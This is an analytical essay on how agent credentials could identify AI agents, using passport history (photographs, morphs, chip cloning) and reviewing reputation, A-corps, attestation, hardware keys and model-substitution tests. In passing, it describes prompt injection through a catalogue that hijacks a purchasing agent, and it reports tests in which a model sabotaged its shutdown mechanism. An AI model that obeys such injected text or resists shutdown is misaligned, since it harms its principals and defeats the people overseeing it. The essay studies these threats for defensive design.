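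Experience did not help in any of the three tests. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to "break the face into parts and compare each segment". This resembles how a clerk composed a written description, and it apparently did not make them more accurate. White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little on the job because they rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers got everything right, while others scored below 70% on a test where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend selecting staff for their ability to match faces.

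### One impostor in 10,000 travellers

If one traveller in 10,000 were an impostor, and border officers made errors at the rates from the face-to-face test in Sydney, the results for a million travellers would be as follows.

| | Accepted | Challenged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightful holders | 939,906 | 59,994 | 999,900 |
| Impostors | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The officers catch 86 of the 100 impostors, but they also challenge about 60,000 honest travellers, so only about one in 700 of the people they challenge is an impostor. There are so many honest travellers that wrongly challenging 6% of them produces far more challenges than there are impostors.

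The check is still useful because it lowers the share of impostors among accepted travellers from one in 10,000 to about one in 67,000. A challenge could lead to a few questions or a second opinion rather than a refusal of entry.

But no busy airport could question 6% of its passengers at length, so officers would have to give people the benefit of the doubt more often, and would then accept more than 14% of impostors. The officers in Sydney also knew they were taking a test, and about half of the photographs they saw were fraudulent. An officer who has not met an impostor for months may be less suspicious.

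The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) says that the true number of impostors at borders is unknown. If the rate were one in 100,000, only about one challenge in 7,000 would involve an impostor.

### Look-alikes, morphs and automated gates

*Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) explains that people once inserted their own photographs into fraudulent documents, which is difficult with modern passports. Impostors therefore have more reason to borrow or buy the genuine passport of someone who looks similar. A modern dealer has to match customers to passports by face instead of by the written descriptions that von Wedell used.

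A morph, which is a digital blend of two portraits, can let two people share a passport even if they don't naturally look alike. One of them, perhaps someone with no criminal record, submits the morph with an otherwise honest application. The passport office then issues a genuine passport with a picture that resembles both of them. A border officer who looks for alterations will find none, and the digital signature on the chip will be valid. Automated matching can also fail, because the software has to allow for ageing and differences in lighting, and a good morph may be close enough to both faces. The fraud takes place at the passport office, so the office can prevent it by taking the photograph itself instead of accepting one from the applicant.

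Machines now do part of the comparison, but people still supervise them and can override their decisions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) tested how well people do this. Participants judged pairs of faces shown with an on-screen label, like the result from an automated gate. When the label was inconclusive, they correctly rejected only 40–69% of the pairs that showed different people. They generally did even worse when the label was wrong. A gate that wrongly accepts an impostor may therefore mislead the officer who is supposed to catch the error.

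Passport offices also use software to search their records for faces that resemble a new applicant's, which can reveal that someone already has a passport in another name. The software produces a list of candidates, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), people made mistakes on about half of these lists. Trained officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students. Software has improved since these experiments, which may leave people with fewer cases to decide but will not necessarily make them better at deciding the difficult ones that remain.

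### Did photographs work better than words?

Marsden notes that people had suggested adding photographs to passports since the 1850s, and that it took the threat of espionage to bring the change about. After sixty years without photographs, governments introduced them within a few months of the outbreak of war. They were not responding to any measurement of the failures of written descriptions. The experiments on Australian passport officers came a century later and did not include written descriptions for comparison.

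This weakens the third premise of the argument from passports, that photographs bound passports to their holders better than descriptions had. Governments were frightened when they adopted photographs, so the adoption is not good evidence that photographs worked. Governments also kept photographs after the war, but that is not much better evidence, since Britain kept written descriptions of features as well.

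The error rates for written descriptions and photographs can't be compared directly either. In the ideal calculation, a random stranger had a one in 3,600 chance of fitting a written description, while 14% of the impostors in Sydney were accepted. But those impostors were the students who looked most like the people in the photographs, and no clerk ever recorded features as reliably as the calculation assumes.

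There is still good reason to think photographs were an improvement. A portrait records the shape and arrangement of a whole face, including details a clerk has no words for. Two men may both have a "straight" nose and a "round" chin and look nothing like each other, and von Wedell's business relied on this. The premise is plausible if narrowed to the claim that a photograph made it harder to use someone else's passport, provided the issuer had securely attached the right picture.

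The comparison could be far more reliable for agents. Faces are hard to match partly because officers have imperfect eyesight and judgement, whereas a program can check a digital signature almost without error. Faces are also hard to match because some people look alike, and this problem is much worse for agents, since a "photograph" of the purchasing agent's software would match all 10,000 of its copies.

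## Which entity an agent credential identifies

A photograph ties a passport to its holder because a traveller has one body, brings it to every checkpoint and keeps it for life. An agent has no body, and its operator can copy, replace or move any part of it. Anyone designing an agent credential therefore has to decide first whether it identifies the model, the configuration, the running process, the instance or the principal.

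### Twins, ageing faces and family passports

A person's body does not always identify them either. Identical twins can look so alike that one could travel on the other's passport. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, mention a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father. Neither man would admit paternity, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Nobody doubted that there were two men and that only one was the father, whereas with copied agents even the number of parties is open to dispute.

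Passport offices allow for gradual changes in a person's face by making passports expire, sooner for children than for adults. An expiry date gives a supplier much less assurance about an AI agent, because the operator can replace its model overnight. The new model may share nothing with the old one except the name on the agent card, whereas a traveller remains the same person as their face ages.

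Governments have also issued passports to groups. According to the National Archives, one passport in the nineteenth-century United States could cover a man and the wife, children, servants or other women traveling under his protection. He gave their names, ages and relationship to him on his application. The wife's name may be missing, according to a National Archives presentation (2024). About 95% of applicants in the middle of the century were men.

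A hospital could hold one credential for its purchasing agent and the sub-agents that arrange freight, much as a family could travel on one passport. But the number of family members was known before they set out, whereas an agent can start more sub-agents during its task. A sub-agent that contacted a supplier directly would also have no credential of its own to show, just as a wife who parted from her husband had no passport of her own.

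### Five candidates

Otsuka and colleagues warn that confusing levels of identity leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. Adding the instance to their levels gives five entities that an agent credential could identify.

- The model is the trained set of numerical weights. It stays the same until its developer retrains it, but all the developer's customers may be using it at once.
- The configuration is where most identity-related weaknesses arise, according to Otsuka and colleagues, because an attacker can steal an agent's credentials or slip in new instructions without touching the model.
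- The running process is one particular execution of a program on a particular machine. Existing systems can give each process a short-lived certificate, which proves that a trusted process is on the line but not what it will do next.
- The instance is a single copy with its history, which can outlast any one process.
- The principal is the only one of the five with legal standing.

Some researchers would add the persona, the character a model plays. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a paper on which AI systems might deserve moral consideration, points out that two systems could have the same self and still count as two subjects. Douglas and colleagues argue in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that an AI's identity has many coherent boundaries, including the instance, the model and the persona. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek report in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that the same research found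 that changing this boundary altered an agent's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. An agent's own account of what it is would therefore be poor evidence for an issuer.

### How one conversation becomes several instances

Chan and colleagues define an instance as a user together with a history of interaction. They chose this definition because earlier events in a history can affect what the system does next, while events in another history normally cannot. If a malicious message misled the hospital's agent on Monday, a supplier that receives an order from the same session on Tuesday would want to know. Another hospital's agent is unaffected unless the two agents interact or share something, such as a bank account.

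Under this definition, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its reply creates a new instance, because there are now two histories that begin the same way and end differently. Someone who does this five times has six instances, probably without meaning to create any. Instances can also merge. If a program has two users' instances debate each other and gives both users the result, Chan and colleagues count the combination as a third instance, because each user can still continue with the original.

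Chan and colleagues propose linking an instance's ID to the IDs of its ancestors. An incident in the original conversation would then appear in the record of every branch, so it would matter much less where one instance ends and the next begins. But the links may expose an earlier user's private business to a later user's contacts. Chan and colleagues leave open how much of the ancestors' history an ID should include.

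### Four test cases

Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow home internet connection. The hospital's purchasing agent could do the same to compare glove prices. In a second case, the vendor replaces the agent's model overnight but keeps its name, instructions and memory. In a third, the hospital moves the agent's memory to another vendor's system, which runs a different model, and switches the old system off. In a fourth, the agent reads a catalogue containing hidden instructions and starts ordering goods for an attacker.

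The table shows whether each candidate stays the same.

| Candidate | Seventeen copies | Model replaced | Memory moved | Agent hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model | Different | Different | Same |
| Configuration | One configuration | Different | Different | Same |
| Running process | Usually seventeen new ones | Depends on where the model runs | Different | Same |
| Instance (user and history) | Seventeen new ones | Same | Same | Same, with the attack in its history |
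| Principal | One principal | Same | Same | Same |

A credential for the model, the configuration or the principal does not distinguish between the seventeen copies. A credential for the principal may still be enough for the supplier if the hospital has to pay no matter which copy placed the order. An investigator who wants to know why one copy ordered 40,000 gloves needs a credential that identifies the process or the instance.

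When the vendor replaces the model, a credential for the configuration should lapse, because one model may cheat far more often than another, as Gray Swan's tests showed. A credential for the instance would remain valid if an instance is just a user and a history, since neither has changed. If an instance is a running copy of a particular configuration, the new model makes a new instance. The process may stay the same, because many agents run on one company's machine and call a model on another's.

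Moving the memory to a new model separates an agent's records from its behavioural tendencies, which a human traveller carries together. The new system has the record of the discount the supplier promised last week, so it is the same customer for the purpose of that agreement. But the agent's past conduct is weak evidence of how the new model will behave. If the hospital forgot to switch off the old system, two agents would hold the same record and could both claim the discount.

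Hijacking an agent doesn't change any of the entities its credential might identify, so the credential is still accurate, and checking identity alone would not have warned the supplier. A passport is likewise still accurate when a criminal has threatened its holder into carrying a parcel. A record of the instance can help an investigator find out afterwards what the agent read before it placed the orders.

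The best candidate therefore depends on the verifier's purpose. The configuration is the most useful for predicting behaviour, the instance for investigating an incident and the principal for recovering money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes to bind together facts including the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an agent's total identity as the union of its partial identities in every field where it works, and the agent signs to prove that it controls the right key. Under either approach, some of these facts can change while others stay the same. If the model is replaced overnight, the operator and the key remain the same, but the recorded model version is wrong and the recorded behaviour is that of a different model.

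### Thin and thick identity

At the end of Arbel and colleagues' story, three months after the seventeen copies finish, the FBI tells the owner that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. Some of the other agents involved no longer exist.

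Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs in such a case. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules tie bank transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting actors with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the actor that did the harm.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. The principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful principal cannot foresee or watch every decision. If a shop employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, even if the employer is also at fault, because the employee could most easily have prevented it. They think an AI system that pursues a goal will avoid actions whose penalties would set back that goal, though they do not claim that AI systems feel punishment.

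They use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the law has to count correctly. Everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law must punish both to deter either. The correct count depends on how the twins' goals are connected, which the number of bodies does not reveal.

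The same goes for the seventeen copies. If all of them aim only to get cheap gloves for the hospital, a penalty that stops only one will hardly deter them. If each aims to make the purchase itself, they are rivals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the added words also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone might have increased resistance.

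### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal body, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, instead of working out which systems share goals. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but a public registry would identify its owners and list its public keys.

The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as allowing a copy to spend up to $100. The law would treat any action signed with a valid key as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue in its defense that a sub-agent had exceeded its role. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps.

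An A-corp would handle most of the four cases well. Seventeen copies with permissions from one A-corp are one legal party. That party stays the same when the vendor replaces the model, just as a company survives the departure of its whole staff. Memory moved elsewhere does not carry the A-corp's authority unless the keys move too. If a catalogue hijacks an agent that holds a key, the A-corp is liable for the orders, so the supplier has someone to claim against, but this does not stop the attack.

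This largely solves the problem of thin identity, because a victim can trace the A-corp to its owner. How much the victim recovers is less certain, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. Courts could still hold an owner personally liable if, for example, the owner had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues are also open to extending owners' liability if experience shows that this is needed.

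### Would scarce resources make an A-corp coherent?

The case for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues assume that an agent needs resources to achieve any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. Because an A-corp that does harm loses property to its victims, its AI manager has a reason to share broad powers only with systems whose goals match its own, and to give others narrow tasks and watch them. A manager that chooses badly will waste the A-corp's assets until it can no longer pay for computing power. They therefore expect the surviving A-corps to be those that act as single agents with coherent goals.

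Part of this is plausible, since a manager that gave its master key to a rival would soon lose everything it managed. But the argument depends on the manager's own goals staying the same, and the hijacking case shows how they might change. One malicious document could turn a well-run A-corp to an attacker's purposes before any competitor could drive it out of business.

Selection also favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, even if that means breaking the law. Suppose that an A-corp with £50,000 in assets has a 2% chance of causing £1 million of damage. The expected damage is £20,000, but the A-corp's own expected loss is only £1,000, because it can't lose more than its assets. A £5,000 precaution that removes the risk would therefore cost the A-corp more than it saves, even though it would prevent £20,000 of expected damage. Compulsory insurance or a larger deposit would narrow this gap,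 but then a regulator would be doing part of what scarcity is supposed to do under the theory.

Owners can weaken the pressure in other ways. An owner who keeps putting money into a badly run A-corp protects it from failure. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp if its AI managers were using those assets for their own goals. They expect registration and start-up costs to discourage AI systems from setting up a new A-corp for every instance, though that depends on how high governments set those costs.

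The evidence so far concerns only an early step in the argument. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties. It shows that models can react to incentives, but not that a large group of them would organise itself into one coherent actor. Ordinary companies have faced limited resources and competition for centuries and still suffer from embezzlement and conflict between departments. Even if A-corps were no better, they would give victims a named body to sue and an owner to trace.

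### The argument against reputation

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot motivate agents built on language models to behave well, although many designers hope it will, as it does for sellers on eBay. Reputation informs buyers, but it also gives bad sellers a reason to improve, because they lose business. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this incentive to work.

1. The party with the reputation persists from one dealing to the next.
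2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
4. Both the party and the community remember what happened.
5. Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. A loss of reputation hurts it and changes what it does.
7. A new identity is expensive to obtain.
8. Others see the penalty and learn from it.

People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body, which lasts, can suffer and is hard to duplicate. Hu and colleagues find four features of agents that undermine these conditions. An agent is made of parts that its operator can change separately. Its persona can shift with a new prompt or over a long conversation. Its weights do not change as it works, so anything it learns has to be stored in a memory that someone else can wipe or edit. Finally, copying an agent takes almost no resources.

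Their paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have never agreed whether to hold the person or the separate states responsible. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because, unlike the personality states, they do not share a body.

Existing schemes attach reputation to an agent's name, web address or payment account, but its behaviour depends on its configuration. An operator can earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name, or abandon a name with bad ratings and start again under a new one. A rival can also imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its reputation.

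Hu and colleagues take a formula from research on cooperation, in which people keep helping strangers on the basis of reputation only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. If helping costs 4 and brings a benefit of 10, *q* must exceed 0.4. Suppose suppliers have records for 60% of the agents they meet, which is enough. If operators have since changed the model behind half of those records, and an outdated record is worth nothing, suppliers know the reputations of only 30% of the agents, and cooperation breaks down.

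Operators can easily escape penalties when new identities are cheap. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses an operator that cheats once, gives up its agent's reputation and returns under a new identity. Suppose the reputation is worth £5,000 in future profit, a newcomer can expect £4,500, and a new identity costs £100. Switching identities then costs the operator only £600, so any fraud that brings in more than that is profitable.

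Faking a good reputation can cost even less. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on public blockchains, and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent. A single invented feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, and it cost $0.0027 on the cheapest of three blockchains and $0.055 on the most expensive.

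These findings are a particular problem for *The Agent Economy* (2026), which envisages agents that act independently of any human sponsor and pledge their reputations as collateral. A lender would gain little by seizing a reputation that the borrower could replace for a few cents.

### Penalties for the principal

One reply is that the penalty can fall on the agent's principal instead. If a hospital's agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the hospital, refuse its future orders and warn other suppliers. The hospital continues to exist, remembers the penalty and cannot easily take on a new identity. It can also change the agent's instructions or buy a better agent.

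Hu and colleagues accept that this works where an identifiable operator stands behind the agent. They expect it to work less well as agents pass tasks down long chains, so that the person blamed had little understanding or control of what happened. It fails for agents with no principal, such as those created by other agents or still running after their owners have abandoned them. They think agents are heading in this direction. The reply still works for any agent whose principal is identifiable and in control of it, and a supplier can protect itself from many of the others by refusing agents whose principal it cannot identify.

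Researchers also disagree about whether a penalty has to hurt. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to prison. It might write a convincing apology, but the lesson would vanish when the operator cleared its context, the text that the model is working from. This shows that the agent may not learn from past punishment, but the prospect of future punishment might still deter it. An operator could state the penalty for cheating in every copy's instructions, and by Arbel and colleagues' reasoning, a goal-directed agent would then take the penalty into account. The operator has to write and maintain those instructions, so this deterrence also relies on a principal who has something to lose.

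*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the opposite view to Hu and colleagues and treats trust and reputation as the foundation of large-scale delegation. It would place strict limits on low-trust agents, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, and let those with good reputations work with little supervision. A cap limits the damage from a bad judgement. However, Hu and colleagues point out that an agent could complete thousands of tiny transactions honestly in a few hours and then exploit its record in one large one. To prevent this, the cap would have to rise with the total value of an agent's honest transactions, not their number.

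Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents, which goes further than their argument supports. A record of past behaviour can help a supplier predict what an agent will do even if the agent is indifferent to its reputation, just as a car's reliability record helps a buyer, provided the agent's configuration stays stable. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation whenever the model, instructions, tools or memory change. They admit that nobody has settled how fine-grained this should be. An agent's memory changes with almost every message, so resetting its reputation after every change would erase it many times a day, while ignoring memory would let an agent keep its reputation after learning to cheat from a teammate.

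## Attestation, keys and behavioural tests as ways to recognise an agent

Tying an agent's reputation to its configuration helps a supplier only if the supplier can tell which configuration it is dealing with. The supplier can't rely on an agent card for this, because the operator writes it.

Engineers have proposed three better kinds of evidence. Protected hardware can sign a report of the software it is running, an agent can prove that it holds a secret key, and a tester can compare a model's answers with those of a reference copy.

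### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another is running. It often relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it even from the machine's operating system. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor signs a report with its attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer.

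For the hospital's purchasing agent, a full check could work like this.

1. The vendor hashes the model file, the instructions and the tool list, then hashes the three results together to get one approved value, *a* = H(H(model) ‖ H(instructions) ‖ H(tools)). Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one string after another.
2. When the agent connects, the supplier sends a challenge *n*, a random number that it has never used before.
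3. The hospital's hardware hashes the software it has loaded in the same way, which gives *m*, and signs *m* and *n* together.
4. The supplier checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the report contains the right *n*, and that *m* = *a*.

If someone has raised the spending limit in the agent's instructions, *m* no longer equals *a* and the supplier refuses the order. A wholesaler that recorded yesterday's report can't reuse it, because it contains yesterday's challenge.

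The supplier could also leave the checking to a specialist. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the standard architecture, in which the attester produces the evidence, a separate verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result.

A match is evidence that the machine started with the approved software. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the hardware isolates the software, whether the approved values are up to date, and how far the supplier trusts the manufacturer. The supplier must also decide whose approved values to accept. If they come from the hospital, a match shows that the hospital approved this software, but not that it chose well.

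Many agents call a model that runs on another company's machine. The hospital's hardware can then hash the agent's instructions and tools but not the model, so the model's host would have to provide its own report.

Attestation identifies a kind of agent, not an individual, so a dishonest wholesaler could run a genuine copy of the purchasing agent on genuine hardware and get a valid report. The supplier can also learn about the operator from the report, such as the make of processor and, if the vendor publishes its approved values, which product and version the hospital uses. The report does not reveal the wording of the instructions, but a supplier that guessed the exact wording could confirm it by hashing the guess.

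Legitimate updates cause trouble because even correcting a spelling mistake changes *m*. If the vendor updates the agent at 2 a.m. and the supplier receives the new approved value at 9 a.m., the supplier will reject genuine orders for seven hours. The vendor also has to withdraw the old value, or an attacker could run an old version with a known weakness and still pass.

### Workload identity

Many companies already use a simpler kind of attestation for ordinary software. SPIFFE is a set of open specifications for giving each running program, or workload, a short-lived identity document. SPIRE is software that implements those specifications.

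According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, administrators register the conditions a program must meet to receive a particular identity. The hospital might register "purchasing agent" for any program that runs under a certain user account, from a certain folder, on its own servers. A helper program on each server first proves which machine it is on, for instance with a document from the cloud provider, which the central SPIRE server checks with that provider. When a program asks for an identity, the helper gets the program's details from the operating system and compares them with the registered conditions. If they match, the program receives a certificate, which it can use to open an encrypted connection to another program.

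These conditions usually concern accounts, folders and machines. If an employee rewrote the purchasing agent's instructions, the agent would get the same certificate as before. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". This makes legitimate updates easy but also hides harmful changes.

Otsuka and colleagues also write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies running at once. In SPIRE, this depends on how specific the administrators make the conditions, because copies on one server that meet the same conditions receive the same identity.

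The certificate reveals which organisation runs the agent, and outsiders can use it only by prior arrangement. *workload identity in a hurry* (2026), a practitioner's guide, compares the certificate to a passport and the arrangement to an agreement between two countries to accept each other's passports. A supplier that has never dealt with the hospital has no such arrangement, so it cannot use the certificate.

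### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) proposes applying the same approach to an agent's model, tools and instructions. Each organisation would certify its own agents and exchange public keys with the organisations it deals with. The hospital would write the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the instructions into its agent's identity token. Every request would carry a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the supplier would compare the report with the token.

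Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation, using 14 kinds of attack on agents built on five language models. They tried each attack 75 times, running each of five wordings three times on every model. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Switching on every check raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, while normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%). The table shows what attestation contributed.

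| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing one of its tools | 81% | 100% |
| Changing its instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data it reads | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a program that compares two values will always notice when they differ. The simulation did not test the harder problem of stopping an attacker from falsifying the value. Everything ran in a single process, with no signed reports or protected hardware.

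The replacement model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so the check must have compared the model's name or settings rather than a hash of its weights. It would not have detected a host running a different model under the same name.

The simulation also had each organisation check its own agent before that agent answered a request, but the glove supplier needs to check somebody else's agent. Nguyen and Husain have released software that can check another organisation's agent, but they did not use it to produce their results, and it can't detect a false report from a machine that an attacker controls.

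The timings need similar caution. Together, all the checks on one request took about 174 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call of a second or more. Attestation took only 0.2 microseconds of this, partly because no hardware had to sign anything.

### The challenge that a passport chip answers

To keep out a wholesaler with its own copy of the agent, the supplier needs to check for something the hospital's agent has and the copy lacks. Passport offices faced a similar problem with chips, because the signature on a chip's data stays valid when the data is copied. In 2006 the security researcher Lukas Grunwald copied the data from a passport chip to an ordinary smartcard with a simple file-transfer tool.

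The international passport standard, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), therefore covers ways to authenticate the chip itself as well as its data. Regula's *Security Mechanisms for Electronic Documents* describes one of them, active authentication. The chip keeps a private key in protected memory that no terminal can read. The border terminal sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the terminal checks the signature with the public key stored in the passport data. Grunwald's smartcard would have failed this check because it had no private key.

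This is proof of possession, in which the holder of a secret key signs a fresh challenge to show that it has the key. Researchers have found ways around it in passports. In 2005 Marc Witteman showed that an attacker could recover the private key by measuring the chip's power consumption. In 2008 Jeroen van Beek showed that removing active authentication from the index of a copied chip could make inspection systems skip the challenge. Active authentication is optional for the states that issue passports, so a border terminal can't reject every passport that lacks it. A glove supplier, however, can refuse any agent that leaves out the proof.

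A correct answer shows that the chip is the original, but not who is carrying it. A stolen passport also passes the challenge, so the officer still has to look at the photograph.

### Hardware keys for agents

Many agents still use secrets that anyone can copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. In a 2025 attack on the software package Nx, malicious code collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

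Ganesan proposes keys that such code could not collect. A separate program, the authenticator, would keep them in the machine's secure hardware, with a different key for each agent and each service, and the model would never see them. When the purchasing agent placed an order, the software running the agent would take the supplier's address from the live connection. The authenticator would then sign that address, the supplier's challenge, the requested action and a counter together. If a hidden message lured the agent to a fake supplier, the authenticator would have no key for that address, so the fake supplier would get no useful signature.

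The counter helps expose clones because it must rise with every signature. Suppose an attacker copies the key when the counter is at 41. The hospital's agent places an order with counter 42, and the clone later sends 42 as well. The supplier sees that the number has not risen and revokes the credential. But if the clone goes first, its order succeeds, and the supplier discovers the problem only when the hospital's agent sends 42.

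Each manufacturer's hardware produces a different kind of report, so Ganesan translates them into four levels.

- Level 0 means that ordinary software holds the key.
- Level 1 covers key stores without separate hardware, and cloud workload identity.
- Level 2 means that dedicated secure hardware holds the key.
- Level 3 means that the key is in a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it.

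A supplier could accept small orders at level 1 and require level 2 for large ones.

A hardware key identifies an individual agent, since the wholesaler's copy of the agent does not have it. This works only if no other program can use the key. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, according to Ganesan, so malware on the hospital's computer might get a signature from the authenticator. If the hospital let 50 copies of its agent share a key, the supplier would take them for a single agent.

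Below level 3, a key can stay the same through any update to the agent. The hospital does not need a new credential every time the vendor corrects a mistake, but the vendor can switch to a cheaper model without the supplier noticing. At level 3, the hardware releases the key only if the software matches an expected measurement. The supplier can then tell that this is the agent it dealt with last week and that approved software is running it, but the hospital has to approve a new measurement whenever that software changes.

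Separate keys also make it harder for two suppliers to discover that they serve the same agent, although hardware evidence may still let them link their records. Ganesan proposes reducing this risk by sending suppliers only the level. Nobody has yet built the full authenticator, so nobody has measured its speed or how people would cope with it.

### Comparing a model's answers with a reference copy

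If a model's host will not provide attestation, a tester can identify the model only from its answers. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor pays a hosting company for an expensive model. The host could save money by running a cheaper one under the same name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check for this by testing whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester sends 25 prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. In simplified form, the test calculates

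*D* = *S*(service, service) + *S*(reference, reference) − 2 × *S*(service, reference),

where *S* is the average number of matching positions. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as within them, and *D* will be close to zero. If answers within each set match in 12 positions on average but answers across the sets match in only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new sets many times and recalculate *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester flags the service.

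With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. When they swapped in a different model, the test caught every swap except some between related Llama models, where it caught about three-quarters. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. The flagged hosts were not necessarily cheating, since a host may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly, but some of the services differed more from Meta's version than a different model would have.

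A dishonest host trying to avoid detection would replace only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a host replaced a fifth of the answers, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. It also reports large differences between honest services that ran the same model on different software.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. The tester needs the weights of the claimed model, and uses them to calculate how improbable each answer from the service is. Each answer gets a score,

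*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation,

where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to each token, added up over the answer. Most answers from the claimed model score near zero, and few score above 3.

Honest hosts use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These settings tend to shift all the answers' scores together, whereas substitution produces a few unusual scores. The tester finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one case, an alarm required more than 7 such answers out of 200. A host that replaced 10% of the answers would substitute about 20, so roughly eight of those would have to score above 3 to raise the alarm.

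The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a host replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It nearly always detected substitutes from another developer. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which the test caught 33–69% of the time in three settings and almost never in a fourth. With short answers and the same limit of 200 requests, two older tests detected no substitutes. One was based on Gao and colleagues' test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each answer among many that the reference model gives to the same prompt.

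Developers keep the weights of many leading models secret. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tests models without their weights by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favour certain answers, so the pattern of their answers works like a fingerprint. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models. The tester first records the pattern from a trusted source, perhaps the developer's own service, and later compares the suspect service with it.

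The threshold for accepting a match can be strict or lenient. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts other models. The table compares the three tests.

| Test | Answers per audit | Substitution caught | Genuine services flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77.4% (median) of compressed or watermarked models | 5% by design |
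| Mei and colleagues | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% |
| Bruckner, all 40 question-and-language pairs | About 600 single words | 92.7% of other models | 7.3% |
| Bruckner, eight pairs | About 120 single words | 89.4% of other models | 10.6% |

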